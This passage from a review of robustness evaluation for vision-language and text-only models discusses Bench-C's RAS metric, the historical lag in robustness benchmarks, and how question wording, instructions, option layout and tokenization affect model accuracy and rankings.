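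However, repeated runs of the same item should not be counted as separate items. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which is far too small because the simulated model was tested on only 20 tasks. Variants of a question can be miscounted in the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases, and Kelly and colleagues resample whole families.

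### Bench-C and the case against accuracy

All of these scores are calculated from right and wrong answers. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* that this is too crude for measuring the effect of image corruptions. They made a benchmark, Bench-C, and a score for it.

They object that many items in existing benchmarks get the same answer from most models whatever happens to the image, and that these items mask differences between models. To find better ones, they collected about 4,000 questions from six benchmarks, including MMBench. Three small models answered them under 19 corruptions at five levels of severity. For each question, model and corruption, they measured how much the five answers varied:

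$$\frac{1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2}{1 - 1/K},$$

where $K$ is the number of options and $\pi_k$ is the share of the answers that went to option $k$. Five identical answers give 0. On a four-option question, three answers of B and two of C give 0.64. Sui and colleagues averaged these values for each question, dropped the questions with an average of zero, and selected 849 of the rest for high variability and varied content.

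Unaffected items do shrink the differences between models. If two models differ by 20 points on 100 sensitive items, adding 900 items that no corruption affects reduces the gap to 2 points. But the noise in a paired comparison shrinks almost as much, so the gap is about as easy to detect as before. Selecting sensitive items makes the gap larger and saves computing time. However, a drop on Bench-C does not estimate the drop on ordinary questions, because the selection favours questions on which answers change.

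Accuracy also misses any degradation that leaves the chosen answer the same. Suppose a model gives "four people" a probability of 90% on the clear waiting-room photograph and 40% on a blurred copy, with the rest spread evenly over three other options. It is right both times, so accuracy doesn't change, but slightly more blur might tip it over. Sui and colleagues' alternative, the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS), uses the option probabilities $p_k$ to compute two quantities:

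$$S = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log K}, \qquad C = \big|\mathbf{1}[\text{right}] - \max_k p_k\big|.$$

$S$ is the model's uncertainty, from 0 (all the probability on one option) to 1 (equal probability for every option). $C$ is its calibration error, which is small if the model is confident and right or unsure and wrong. With $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ for the changes caused by the corruption, and $[x]_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise,

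$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+.$$

A higher RAS is better. The second term is an extra penalty for becoming more certain while calibration gets worse, and the third is for becoming less certain while calibration improves. In the waiting-room example, $C$ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and uncertainty also rises, so neither penalty applies and RAS is −0.5. If the model instead went from a right answer at 60% confidence to a wrong one at 95%, $C$ would rise by 0.55, uncertainty would fall by about 0.6, and RAS would be about −0.9.

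The best evidence for the objection comes from cases in which a mild corruption raised accuracy. Sui and colleagues found 28 of these, all with a negative RAS. In one, the model Falcon2-VLM gained 0.4 points when the images were slightly warped, because 69 wrong answers became right and 66 right answers became wrong. An evaluator can detect these changes without probabilities by counting them in each direction, as Wani and colleagues did. Worst-case accuracy would also fall because of the 66 lost answers. The example therefore shows a problem with using net accuracy drops, but doesn't rule out every score based on right and wrong answers.

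RAS can give a model a positive score on an item it never answered correctly, for example when it was wrong at 90% confidence and is still wrong at 50%. RAS also needs the option probabilities, so evaluators can't compute it for many closed models. In practice, it ranks models almost the same way as accuracy drop does. When Sui and colleagues ranked 13 models by both measures, only 5 of the 78 pairs swapped places (τ = 0.87), and the accuracy drops in each of those pairs were less than one point apart.

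Qwen2.5-VL came last in both rankings, although it was the most accurate model on clean images. Its accuracy fell by 11.5 points from 66.7%, whereas Emu3-Chat's fell by only 4.1 points from 35.2%. Sui and colleagues suggest that stronger models depend on finer visual detail, which corruption destroys. Emu3-Chat also started much closer to chance, so its accuracy had less room to fall. If every question had four options, Emu3-Chat lost about 40% of its margin over guessing, while Qwen2.5-VL lost about 28%.

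Rehman and Shafique criticise Bench-C for not showing what kind of reasoning fails. Their index averages four quantities: the relative drop in accuracy, the change in calibration error, the loss of variety in the model's answers, and a weighted count of failures by type. Other weightings gave very similar results. When a model provides no confidence values, they average the other three quantities and treat the result as comparable with the four-part score, which is doubtful. If calibration error changed by 0.04 and the other three quantities were all 0.20, the index would be 0.16 for a model that reports its confidence and 0.20 for one that behaves identically but doesn't report it.

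## Whether vision-language benchmarks lagged text-only ones, and why

Most of the vision-language tests described so far date from 2025 or 2026, which seems late for such a basic question. Sterz and colleagues also considered it late, writing that some text-only benchmarks already had robustness measures while vision-language benchmarks were "just starting to include robustness". The only earlier vision-language example they give in that passage is MMBench.

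For the most part, robustness studies of vision-language models (VLMs) were fewer than those of text-only models and came roughly one to two years later. Some did exist, including a large test of reworded questions published in 2019. The scores people usually quote for VLMs largely ignored robustness, but so did the usual scores for text-only models.

### Text-only tests, 2017 to 2024

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), an influential early test, added one sentence to the end of a Wikipedia paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it. For example, one question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence gave the jersey number of another quarterback in the invented "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model switched its answer to that player. Across 16 models, the average F1 score (a measure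 of word overlap with the reference answer) fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

That result is a worst case, because the procedure tried up to five sentences and kept the most harmful one. With a single sentence chosen at random, the models still averaged 46.6%, a loss of about 29 points. People lost 3.4 points on the same kind of test, so the added sentences made the questions only slightly harder.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned such experiments into a general method called CheckList. Its invariance tests change the input in ways that should not affect the output, and its directional tests change it in ways that should shift the output in a known direction. The researchers applied both to commercial software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another changed the output of Google's system in 20.8% of cases. Like prediction-preservation,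 invariance tests need no answer key.

Robustness became part of a broad benchmark in November 2022, with *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). HELM tested 30 language models on 16 core tasks. On 14 of these tasks, it also made small changes to the questions, such as common misspellings or different capitalisation, and reported each model's worst-case performance next to its ordinary accuracy. TNLG v2, one of the most accurate models, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories when the questions were altered. For two tasks, HELM also used edits that change the correct answer, taken from the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues.

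Later work looked at prompt layout. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, which searches for the best and worst layouts of the same prompt. Changes to details such as spacing, capital letters and separators moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 points on a single task, though the median gap over ten random layouts was 7.5 points. *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024) extended this work to school mathematics, using templates to generate versions of existing problems with different names and numbers.

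### Vision-language tests, 2017 to 2024

Vision-language researchers started at almost the same time, but on a different problem. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced VQA-CP, a version of the VQA data in which the common answers differ between the training questions and the test questions. A model that had learned to answer "tennis" whenever a question mentioned sport would do badly. All the existing models tested scored much lower than on the original data, and two of them, SAN and NMN, swapped places in the ranking. VQA-CP measures how far models rely on memorised answers, but it doesn't contain several variants of each item, so it can't show whether a model still answers correctly when an item is changed.

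Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) did test rewording, in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*. They took one question for each of 40,504 VQAv2 images and had people reword each question in three ways. Other people checked the rewordings for changes in meaning and grammatical errors. These checkers rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings, about 1%, and the writers replaced those.

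Shah and colleagues' consensus score uses the same formula as pass^k, with an item's four wordings in place of repeated tries. At $k=4$ it is worst-case accuracy, except that they also accepted answers that earned only partial credit. The MUTAN model scored 56.7% at $k=1$ and 32.8% at $k=4$. So a worst-case score over human rewordings existed more than three years before HELM, and it was computed on many more images than most current benchmarks have.

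Broader studies followed in 2022. *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues, 2022) applied 90 visual and 35 text changes to a task in which a model finds the video clip that matches a sentence. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 models with 17 kinds of image change and 16 kinds of text change. Its five tasks included captioning and image retrieval, but not visual question answering. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) included visual question answering. It compared 11 ways of adapting a pretrained model to a task, under 96 image corruptions and 87 text corruptions.

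Schiappa and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues found that image or video changes did more damage than text changes, while Chen and colleagues found the opposite. The results probably differ because the three studies used different models, tasks and changes. For example, a heavy blur can easily do more harm than a typo, and deleting the nouns from a question can do more harm than a mild blur.

MMBench, released by Liu, Duan and colleagues in July 2023, is an important exception to the claimed lag. Its main score uses circular evaluation, which asks a question once for each rotation of its answer options and counts it as right only if the model answers correctly every time. In their example, a model counts apples correctly in three rotations but not the fourth, so it gets no credit. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of vision-language benchmarks, reports that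 this method typically lowers a model's score by 10–20%. HELM reported robustness alongside accuracy, whereas MMBench required one narrow kind, robustness to the order of the options, for any credit.

*VHELM*, the vision-language counterpart of HELM, came out in October 2024 and covers 22 models and nine aspects of performance, including robustness. To measure robustness, the researchers used HELM's method to add typos to questions from VQAv2 and another dataset, and found only slight differences in accuracy. They also used sketches and unusual pictures, but these are new items, not variants of existing ones.

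### How large the lag was

HELM and VHELM offer the clearest comparison because they share a framework, and VHELM came out 23 months after HELM. The delay was similar for prompt layout. FormatSpread appeared in October 2023, and Rosenthal and colleagues published their study of layouts in multiple-choice VQA in 2025. The gap was smaller for rewording. Ribeiro and colleagues cite text-only studies of noise and adversarial changes from 2018, a year before Shah and colleagues published their dataset.

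There were probably also fewer vision-language studies. Chen and colleagues called robustness research on multimodal models "still rare" in 2023, and contrasted it with the many toolkits for language. As late as 2026, Saxena and colleagues described the robustness of VLMs as less systematically studied than that of image classifiers. Such remarks may overstate the gap, since people who introduce a new test have a reason to stress how little came before it. For example, Qiu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no benchmark dataset for altered image-text inputs, almost four years after Shah and colleagues had announced theirs.

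### The scores people quote

VHELM provides firmer evidence about published evaluations. It records which aspects of each model had already been tested, counting benchmark papers, technical reports and launch announcements. It lists a robustness test for only 4 of the 22 models, compared with a knowledge test for 15. The newest of these models dates from August 2024, so the list doesn't cover what OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Alibaba's Qwen team have reported since.

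More recent scores on MMMU-Pro have the same gap. Vals AI's 2026 results use one prompt layout and one attempt per question. The official MMMU-Pro score averages results from two presentations of each question, so it can't show whether a model gets the same questions right in both.

Text-only benchmarks did not test robustness much better. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues described reporting results for a single prompt format as standard practice. *perturber* (2026), which presents a service for altering test questions, still describes language models as evaluated on clean, fixed benchmarks. It cites a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues in which a single type of change reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases.

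Even HELM's simplified version, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), stopped measuring robustness, on the grounds that the robustness scores, "at least the simple ones", had correlated well with accuracy. This argument is reasonable for ranking models on mild typos, but weaker for predicting how far a particular model's accuracy will fall. A correlation across 30 models is compatible with large individual losses, such as TNLG v2's 34 points, and a user who chose that model for its accuracy would have had no warning. The software behind HELM and VHELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's documentation page, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

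The contrast Sterz and colleagues drew holds for research benchmarks but mostly disappears for the scores people quote. A good explanation of the lag therefore has to identify something that differed between vision-language and text-only research.

### What differed between the fields

The simplest explanation is that the models themselves came later. By 2022, Liang and colleagues could send the same kind of prompt to 30 language models. When Liu and colleagues released MMBench the next year, they complained that many early VLM papers showed selected examples and did little measurement. In December 2023, the HELM team was still working on how to evaluate models like GPT-4V. Older VQA systems typically chose from a fixed list of answers and took no instructions, so nobody had reason to test their sensitivity to option labels or prompt layout. This explanation is a conjecture. It fits the two-year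 delays well, but it fits rewording less well, because people could reword questions for the older systems too, as Shah and colleagues did.

There is more direct support for the explanation that researchers studied robustness in images and in language separately. Computer-vision researchers mostly tested models on degraded photographs. Their standard test was ImageNet-C (2019), which adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression at several levels of severity. Language researchers tested models on typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences. Schiappa and colleagues note that work on realistic changes had treated images and language independently, and Qiu and colleagues describe a large literature on each but very little on both together.

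VHELM shows the effect of this separation. It inherited typo tests from its text-only predecessor but didn't test blur or compression, although ImageNet-C had included both five years earlier. Combining image and text tests can't have been very hard, though, since Qiu and colleagues took most of their image changes from ImageNet-C and their text changes from existing language research.

Vision-language researchers also had to deal with models that could often answer questions without using the image. In *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019) called dataset bias arguably the most prevalent issue in the field. They also mentioned a lack of robustness to unusual images, but added that benchmarks often didn't measure it. Later researchers continued to screen for questions that could be answered without the image. For MMBench, Liu and colleagues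 gave the questions to several language models without the images. A person then reviewed any question that more than half of the models answered correctly, and removed it if necessary. Yue and colleagues filtered MMMU-Pro in a similar way.

There is strong evidence that researchers cared about blind guessing. It is only a guess that this left them less time for robustness, and MMBench is a counterexample, since it has both circular evaluation and a filter against blind guessing.

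**Difficulty of editing images.** Jia and Liang argued that an image is easier to alter than a sentence without changing the answer. A little noise doesn't change which object a picture shows, but changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. They therefore added sentences instead of paraphrasing the existing ones.

Their argument is about image classification, where an image has one label. For a VLM, whether a flip or a blur preserves the answer depends on the question, so varying the image is somewhat harder. But that difficulty can't explain why vision-language benchmarks also lacked reworded questions, which don't change the image, especially since checkers accepted 99% of the rewordings that Shah and colleagues collected. Answer-changing edits were hard to produce in both fields. Liang and colleagues could include them in only 2 of HELM's 16 core tasks because so few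 contrast sets existed.

Testing every kind of change requires many prompts. Saxena and colleagues used 20% samples of MMBench and MMMU-Pro to keep the work manageable, but their 135 settings still required about 189,000 prompts per model. The full datasets would have required about 946,000, slightly more than VHELM's entire run on 22 models. Schiappa and colleagues point out that an evaluator can alter the image, the text or both, which adds to the work. They tested 66 combinations of image and text changes in addition to the separate changes.

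However, the cost per prompt was probably similar in the two fields. HELM used 12.2 billion tokens for 17.4 million prompts, or about 700 each, partly because its prompts contained worked examples. VHELM's prompts had about 56 text tokens each, or about 630 tokens in total if each image adds 576, as with the encoder described earlier. This comparison is rough because some models use many more tokens per image. HELM was also expensive overall. It cost $38,001 for commercial models and took about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones. Cost can explain why few people ran 135 settings, but not the absence of even the three or four that circular evaluation needs.

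Small test sets are a weak explanation for any lag. They make minor effects harder to detect, but each extra variant also takes less computation to run. In any case, HELM Lite and VHELM had the same limit of 1,000 questions per dataset, and VQAv2's validation set alone has 214,354.

### What the fields had in common

Other proposed explanations apply to both text-only and vision-language research. They may explain why quoted scores leave out robustness results, but not why vision-language research lagged behind.

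One possible explanation is the habit of evaluating models with exams. Exams for people normally ask each question once, and the designers of knowledge tests for language models did the same. Vision-language researchers then borrowed the format. Even *DARE* has a default prompt based on the one for MMLU, a large text-only knowledge test, and VHELM turned questions into multiple choice where possible to make scoring easier. This borrowing is well documented, but it can hardly explain why text-only evaluation was ahead, since the habit came from there.

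The evidence that evaluation software contributed to a lag is mixed. Producing several scores is laborious when a toolkit has one fixed template per benchmark. Text-only researchers had more tools for altering questions, as Chen and colleagues noted. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) describes a toolkit that can add typos to questions and report the change in performance. But having these tools did not lead researchers to use them for the scores they published. *perturber* adds that researchers still tend to write their own code for typos and rewordings in each robustness study, which makes results hard to compare across studies. It offers 68 standard changes to address this.

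Shah and colleagues gave a related explanation in 2019, blaming slow progress on the lack of a benchmark for rewording, and then supplied one. Supplying a dataset was evidently not enough to ensure its use, because five years later VHELM tested robustness on VQAv2 with artificial typos and did not use the human rewordings that already existed for the same data.

Companies also have an interest in reporting their best results. Liang and colleagues found that some of their HELM Lite scores were lower than the ones developers had published. They couldn't determine exactly why, because developers often kept their prompts private, but they noted that developers use custom prompts and sometimes combine several of a model's answers to maximise accuracy. A worst-case score would look much less impressive in an announcement. This is a plausible motive for leaving out robustness results, though there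 is no direct evidence that any company did so for this reason. It also can't fully explain the omission, since the academics who built HELM Lite had no model to sell and still dropped its robustness measure.

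## Changes to the wording and layout of the question

An evaluator can change three parts of a prompt while keeping the image and the content of the answer options the same. The first is the wording of the question. The second is the instruction that tells the model how to respond, such as "Answer with the option letter" or "Think step by step, then give a letter". The third is the layout, such as writing "(A) 3" instead of "A. 3", or putting the options on one line instead of four.

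The three changes test different things, though studies often call them all prompt sensitivity. A new instruction may be a good reason for the model to approach the task differently, but a new layout adds no information, so a change in the answer is hard to justify.

### Rewording the question

In tests from 2026, rewording a question usually had little effect on average accuracy but changed many individual answers. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) includes a simple test that asks for the colour of an object in eight ways. Averaged over three older open-weight models, a reworded question got the same answer as the original 93.9% of the time, and all eight wordings got the same answer on 81.7% of the items. If the rewordings had changed answers independently, that figure would have been about 64%, so the changes were concentrated on certain items.

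InternVL-26B was much less stable in the same test. It followed the image on only 55–57% of items when the question began with "Can you tell me" or "Describe", but on more than 76% with any other wording. Both openings invite a reply that doesn't start with a colour, which may have lowered its scores because the test used the model's token probabilities instead of a written answer.

Medical images are harder for these models, and the answers change more often. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the question changed accuracy by −5.4 to +1.8 points, depending on the model and the task. Yet it changed 5–22% of the answers about how suspicious a mammogram looked, and 3–38% of the answers about breast density. InternVL changed 37.6% of its density answers, while its accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Most changes were from one wrong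 answer to another, which suggests that the models were often guessing.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern for microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the question caused no detectable loss of accuracy in any of four systems, but it changed 8–23% of the answers. The paper calls this instability disqualifying in a clinic, where the same case has to lead to the same diagnosis. That is fair, but consistency is not enough, because a system that consistently gives the wrong diagnosis would be no better.

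*PSF-Med* (2026) tested two small commercial models on reworded medical questions. GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8%. These rates are probably much higher than on ordinary questions, because the test used the 500 questions on which the models in the study had changed their answers most often. The kind of rewording mattered more than the choice between most of the models.

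Average accuracy can therefore stay stable while worst-case accuracy falls sharply. The text-only study *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measured both. GPT-4.1's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 76.3% in the original wording and 73.7% after paraphrasing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 38.3% of questions correctly in the original wording but only 25.0% correctly in every wording. So about a third of its correct SimpleQA answers depended on the wording or on chance.

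### Rewording the instruction

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tested 61 prompts on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and eight open-weight models with 1 to 38 billion parameters. The questions came from the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, the video benchmark MVBench, and MMStar, whose questions are all designed to require the image. The baseline prompt ended the list of options with the sentence "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Most of the other prompts replaced or extended this sentence, and a few changed the layout.

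Some prompts changed accuracy by up to 15%, and the choice of prompt could also affect which model scored higher. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4o 58.3% to 53.5% with the baseline prompt. When scores were averaged over the prompts, excluding the best and worst tenth, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, 57.8% to 57.0%.

Ismithdeen and colleagues also concluded that the two proprietary models were more sensitive than the open-weight ones. They sorted the prompts into 15 categories and counted a category as sensitive for a model if the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of more than 0.78 points across the prompts. The proprietary models exceeded this rather low threshold in all 15 categories. There were only six categories in which at least five of the eight open-weight models exceeded it.

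However, many of these prompts are not neutral. One instructs the model to act as a careless student who overlooks details and often makes mistakes. It cut the proprietary models' accuracy by 50%, which is roughly the result to expect from models that follow the instruction. Another says there is a 25% chance that the answer is A, and a third says that 70% of similar questions had C as the answer. A fourth tells the model to base its answer entirely on the question and the options, which amounts to telling it to ignore the image. Ismithdeen and colleagues classify only 17 of the 61 prompts as neutral and write that an ideal model should struggle with the negative ones.

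The proprietary models are therefore more sensitive partly because they follow the prompt more closely. In the category for bad grammar and typing errors, for example, Ismithdeen and colleagues say that poor language did not harm these models, although their accuracy varied by more than the threshold. That category also includes a prompt that adds "(A/A/A/A)" to the instruction, which did lower their accuracy, so this hint probably caused some of the variation. The proprietary models also did better when the prompt let them reason before giving a letter, which is useful to know but isn't a sign of fragility.

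So the 15% is a poor estimate of how much a harmless change of wording matters. Effects were smaller in tests that used only neutral instructions. *MMPCBench* (2026), which checks whether models point out errors in their input without being asked, compared three neutral instructions on 300 items. For three models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, neither of the benchmark's two scores changed by more than 2.9 points, and the models' ranking stayed the same. With 300 items, changes of this size could be mostly noise.

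*I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026) compared two prompts for classifying memes and found that no model's results differed by more than 4%. Repeating the same prompt gave a standard deviation below 1%, so at least the larger differences probably came from the change of prompt.

But in the tests on tissue slides in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, adding a single line that gave the model a persona significantly changed Qwen3-VL's accuracy. SlideChat, the most stable of the four systems, still changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence that framed the question varied.

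### Changing only the layout

Rosenthal and colleagues varied the layout of the questions but not the wording. They combined four sets of labels (A/B/C/D, a/b/c/d, 1/2/3/4 and I/II/III/IV), four delimiters ("A:", "A.", "A)" and "(A)") and three separators (line break, comma and semicolon), for 48 layouts in total. Seven open-weight models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters answered questions from five datasets in every layout. The researchers asked each question once for each rotation of its options, so a preference for a certain position could not explain the results. The experiment used about 6.8 million prompts.

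The most striking result came from A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions about everyday images that also require general knowledge. LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.4% and ranked sixth of the seven models with the dataset's standard format, which uses lower-case labels in double brackets and line breaks between the options. It scored 89.9% and ranked first when the format was changed to labels like "A." and commas between the options.

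Layout affected the rankings less on the other datasets, though the leader also changed on MME-RealWorld-Lite. On the remaining three datasets, including MMBench, Qwen2.5-VL came first in every layout except one, on one dataset, but the models below it still changed places. On average over all models and datasets, scores were about 6 points higher with upper-case labels than with lower-case ones, and about 6 points lower with double brackets than with a single bracket.

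Larger models were not reliably more stable. Rosenthal and colleagues tested models of different sizes on V\*Bench, a small dataset about details in high-resolution images. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gap between the best and worst layout was 9.1 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.7 points at 32 billion. For Gemma 3, the gap grew from 3.9 points at 4 billion parameters to 5.9 points at 27 billion. The smaller Qwen model beat the larger one in 7 of the 48 layouts.

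Two small commercial models, GPT-5.2-nano and GPT-5.2-mini, each had a gap of 4.2 points between their best and worst layouts, and mini beat nano in every layout. On V\*Bench, 4.2 points is only 25 of 596 prompts, and it is the largest difference among 48 layouts, so some of it may be noise. These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are much more capable than either.

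### Does strict scoring create the sensitivity?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for text-only models comes from the scoring. A new prompt may lead a model to phrase the same correct answer differently, and a rigid scoring program then marks it wrong. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the responses with both the usual automatic methods and a language model as judge.

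On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under automatic scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. For the four open-weight models, using the judge raised the average correlation between the rankings from different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, though, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's, so a judge isn't always necessary.

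This objection applies directly to LLaVA-OneVision's jump from sixth place to first. Rosenthal and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the label exactly, so "A." was wrong if the label was "A". They also allowed the model only as many tokens as the longest label needed. They did tell the models to leave out brackets and dots, and they recorded how many answers were valid labels. The results for LLaVA-OneVision on A-OKVQA show why that matters:

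| Layout | Accuracy | Valid labels | Rank among 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A." with line breaks | 91.1% | 100% | 1 |
| "A." with commas | 89.9% | 100% | 1 |
| "(a)" with line breaks | 42.4% | 47.5% | 6 |
| "(a)" with commas | 3.8% | 4.4% | 7 |
| "I." with line breaks | 59.9% | 99.4% | 7 |

In the "(a)" layout with line breaks, more than half of the answers were not valid labels, but about 89% of the valid ones were right. When Rosenthal and colleagues scored this layout by the probabilities of the labels, corrected for the model's general preference for some labels over others, accuracy rose to 91.4%. So the model could usually identify the right answer but often did not write it in the required form. Failures to follow the instruction therefore played a major role in this layout, which is the paper's most striking example. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that such failures played only a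 minor role overall, which may be true of the average over all models and layouts.

With Roman numerals, by contrast, nearly all the answers were valid labels, yet accuracy was 31 points lower than with "A." and line breaks, and LLaVA-OneVision fell from first place to last. Errors in answer extraction can't explain these changes. The rank reversal is therefore real, although the best evidence for it comes from this pair of layouts rather than the pair Rosenthal and colleagues highlight.

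All seven models ranked in the same order on A-OKVQA in the three layouts that combined upper-case labels and line breaks with a delimiter other than double brackets. A benchmark that always uses such a conventional layout would produce steadier rankings, but it wouldn't reveal that a model fails with Roman numerals.

Scoring by probabilities does not always solve the problem either. It was the automatic method that produced the large swings in the multiple-choice tests by Hua and colleagues. If a template leads a model to begin its response with a full sentence, the probabilities of the answer options at the start of the response may not reflect the answer it would have given.

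The objection is weaker against *Promptception*. Ismithdeen and colleagues compared their extraction program with a human reader on MMStar, and the two matched on 99.7% of InternVL2.5-38B's responses and 99.3% of GPT-4o's. Scoring errors are therefore very unlikely to have caused shifts of several points for those two models, though the other eight models' answers might have been harder to extract.

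Hua and colleagues also had people judge the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions, which they take as evidence that templates hardly matter. For the other 27%, a model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this happened with 48% of the questions. Random sampling can't be the reason, because the models chose the most probable token at every step. The results show that average accuracy is much steadier than it appears under rigid scoring, but not that a model keeps its answer to a given question.

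A year later, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes prompt sensitivity as well documented. It cites a study of 20 text-only models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the prompts changed both scores and rankings. But some of its evidence, such as a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, comes from old models, so the paper does not settle how much the problem affects current models.

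### How a bracket can hide a label

Rosenthal and colleagues trace part of the instability to the tokenizer. Suppose the first option in the waiting-room item appears as "(A) 3":

1. The tokenizer may cut "(A)" into two tokens, "(A" and ")", because its vocabulary contains "(A" as a single unit.
2. The token "A" then no longer appears in front of the option. The model receives the vector for "(A" instead, which can be very different from the vector for "A".
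3. The instruction asks for the bare letter, so the model has to connect the token "A" with an option that the prompt marks with another token. Some models manage this and others don't.

Six of the seven models had tokenizers that fused labels in some layouts. In those layouts, accuracy was 43% lower for LLaVA-1.5, 31% lower for LLaVA-OneVision, 18% lower for Qwen2-VL and 5% lower for Phi-3.5. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL lost no accuracy. Gemma 3's tokenizer always kept the label separate, and its accuracy varied least across layouts.

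To see whether a fused token still resembles the bare label, they measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was only 0.03 for LLaVA-1.5, which lost the most, and 0.61 for Phi-4. Qwen2.5-VL does not fit this explanation. It had no trouble, even though it uses the same type of tokenizer as Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision and its similarity, 0.24, was about the same as theirs. Fusion seems to create a difficulty that some models have learned to handle.

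The results for LLaVA-OneVision also cast doubt on the last step. Its tokenizer also splits upper-case "(A)" into two tokens, but the model still scored over 90% with these labels on A-OKVQA. With "(a)", the label probabilities pointed to the right option, so the model still connected the letter with the option. A simpler explanation is that it copied the fused token "(a" from the prompt. The scoring program would reject that as an invalid label, and the model had no tokens left to generate another. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why so few answers were valid and why most of the valid ones were right.

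Either way, the problem is relevant to current benchmarks because MMMU-Pro's official format uses labels like "(A)". An evaluator can run the tokenizer on the labels before the test and choose a layout that keeps them separate.

### Attention to the labels

Some labels work better than others even when the tokenizer keeps all of them intact, which fusion can't explain. To find out why, Rosenthal and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, some heads concentrate on the label it is about to write, as if copying it from the prompt.

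They measured how decisively each head in Qwen2.5-VL did this by its attention margin, which is its attention to the label that gets the most minus its attention to the label with the second most. If a head gives 0.7 of its attention to B and 0.1 to D, its margin is 0.6. For each of the four label sets, they listed the ten heads with the largest average margins on V\*Bench. Four heads appeared on all four lists, and the analysis uses their combined margin.

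Label sets with larger margins had higher accuracy. On V\*Bench, lower-case letters had a margin of 0.65 and an accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 0.50 and 74.3% for Roman numerals. The correlation between margin and accuracy was 0.93 on V\*Bench and 0.93 on A-OKVQA, which was not used to choose the heads.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one model, with five label sets on V\*Bench and four on A-OKVQA. A correlation of 0.93 among four data points could be due to chance, and accuracy on A-OKVQA differed by less than 2 points between the sets. The analysis also can't show that weak attention causes the errors. A model that is unsure of the answer for some other reason might divide its attention between two labels.

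Unfamiliar labels don't fully explain the results either. Qwen2.5-VL scored 76.7% on V\*Bench with "alpha", "beta", "gamma" and "delta" as labels, slightly more than with numbers or Roman numerals. It scored only 60.8% with "key", "desk", "tree" and "sea". Those words have their own meanings and no natural order, either of which could make them confusing as labels.

### Rankings without answer options

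A benchmark can avoid labels altogether by removing the options. Rosenthal and colleagues did this on three datasets and used a language model to compare each free-form answer with a reference sentence. The resulting model rankings agreed moderately with the multiple-choice ones on V\*Bench (τ = 0.67) and on HRBench-4K, another set of high-resolution images (0.52), but hardly at all on A-OKVQA (0.09). The researchers conclude that multiple-choice accuracy is not a reliable guide to how well a model answers without options.

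The A-OKVQA result needs some caution. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 86.8% with options to 30.3% without them, and from first place to last. Many questions about everyday scenes have several defensible answers, and the options indicate which one the question's author had in mind. Without them, a sensible answer can differ from the only reference answer. Five of the seven models also scored between 30.3% and 34.5% without options, so many of the changes in rank were between models that were practically tied. On V\*Bench, where answers such as an object's colour are more clear-cut, most models lost less than 8 points, and the rankings with and without options were much more similar.

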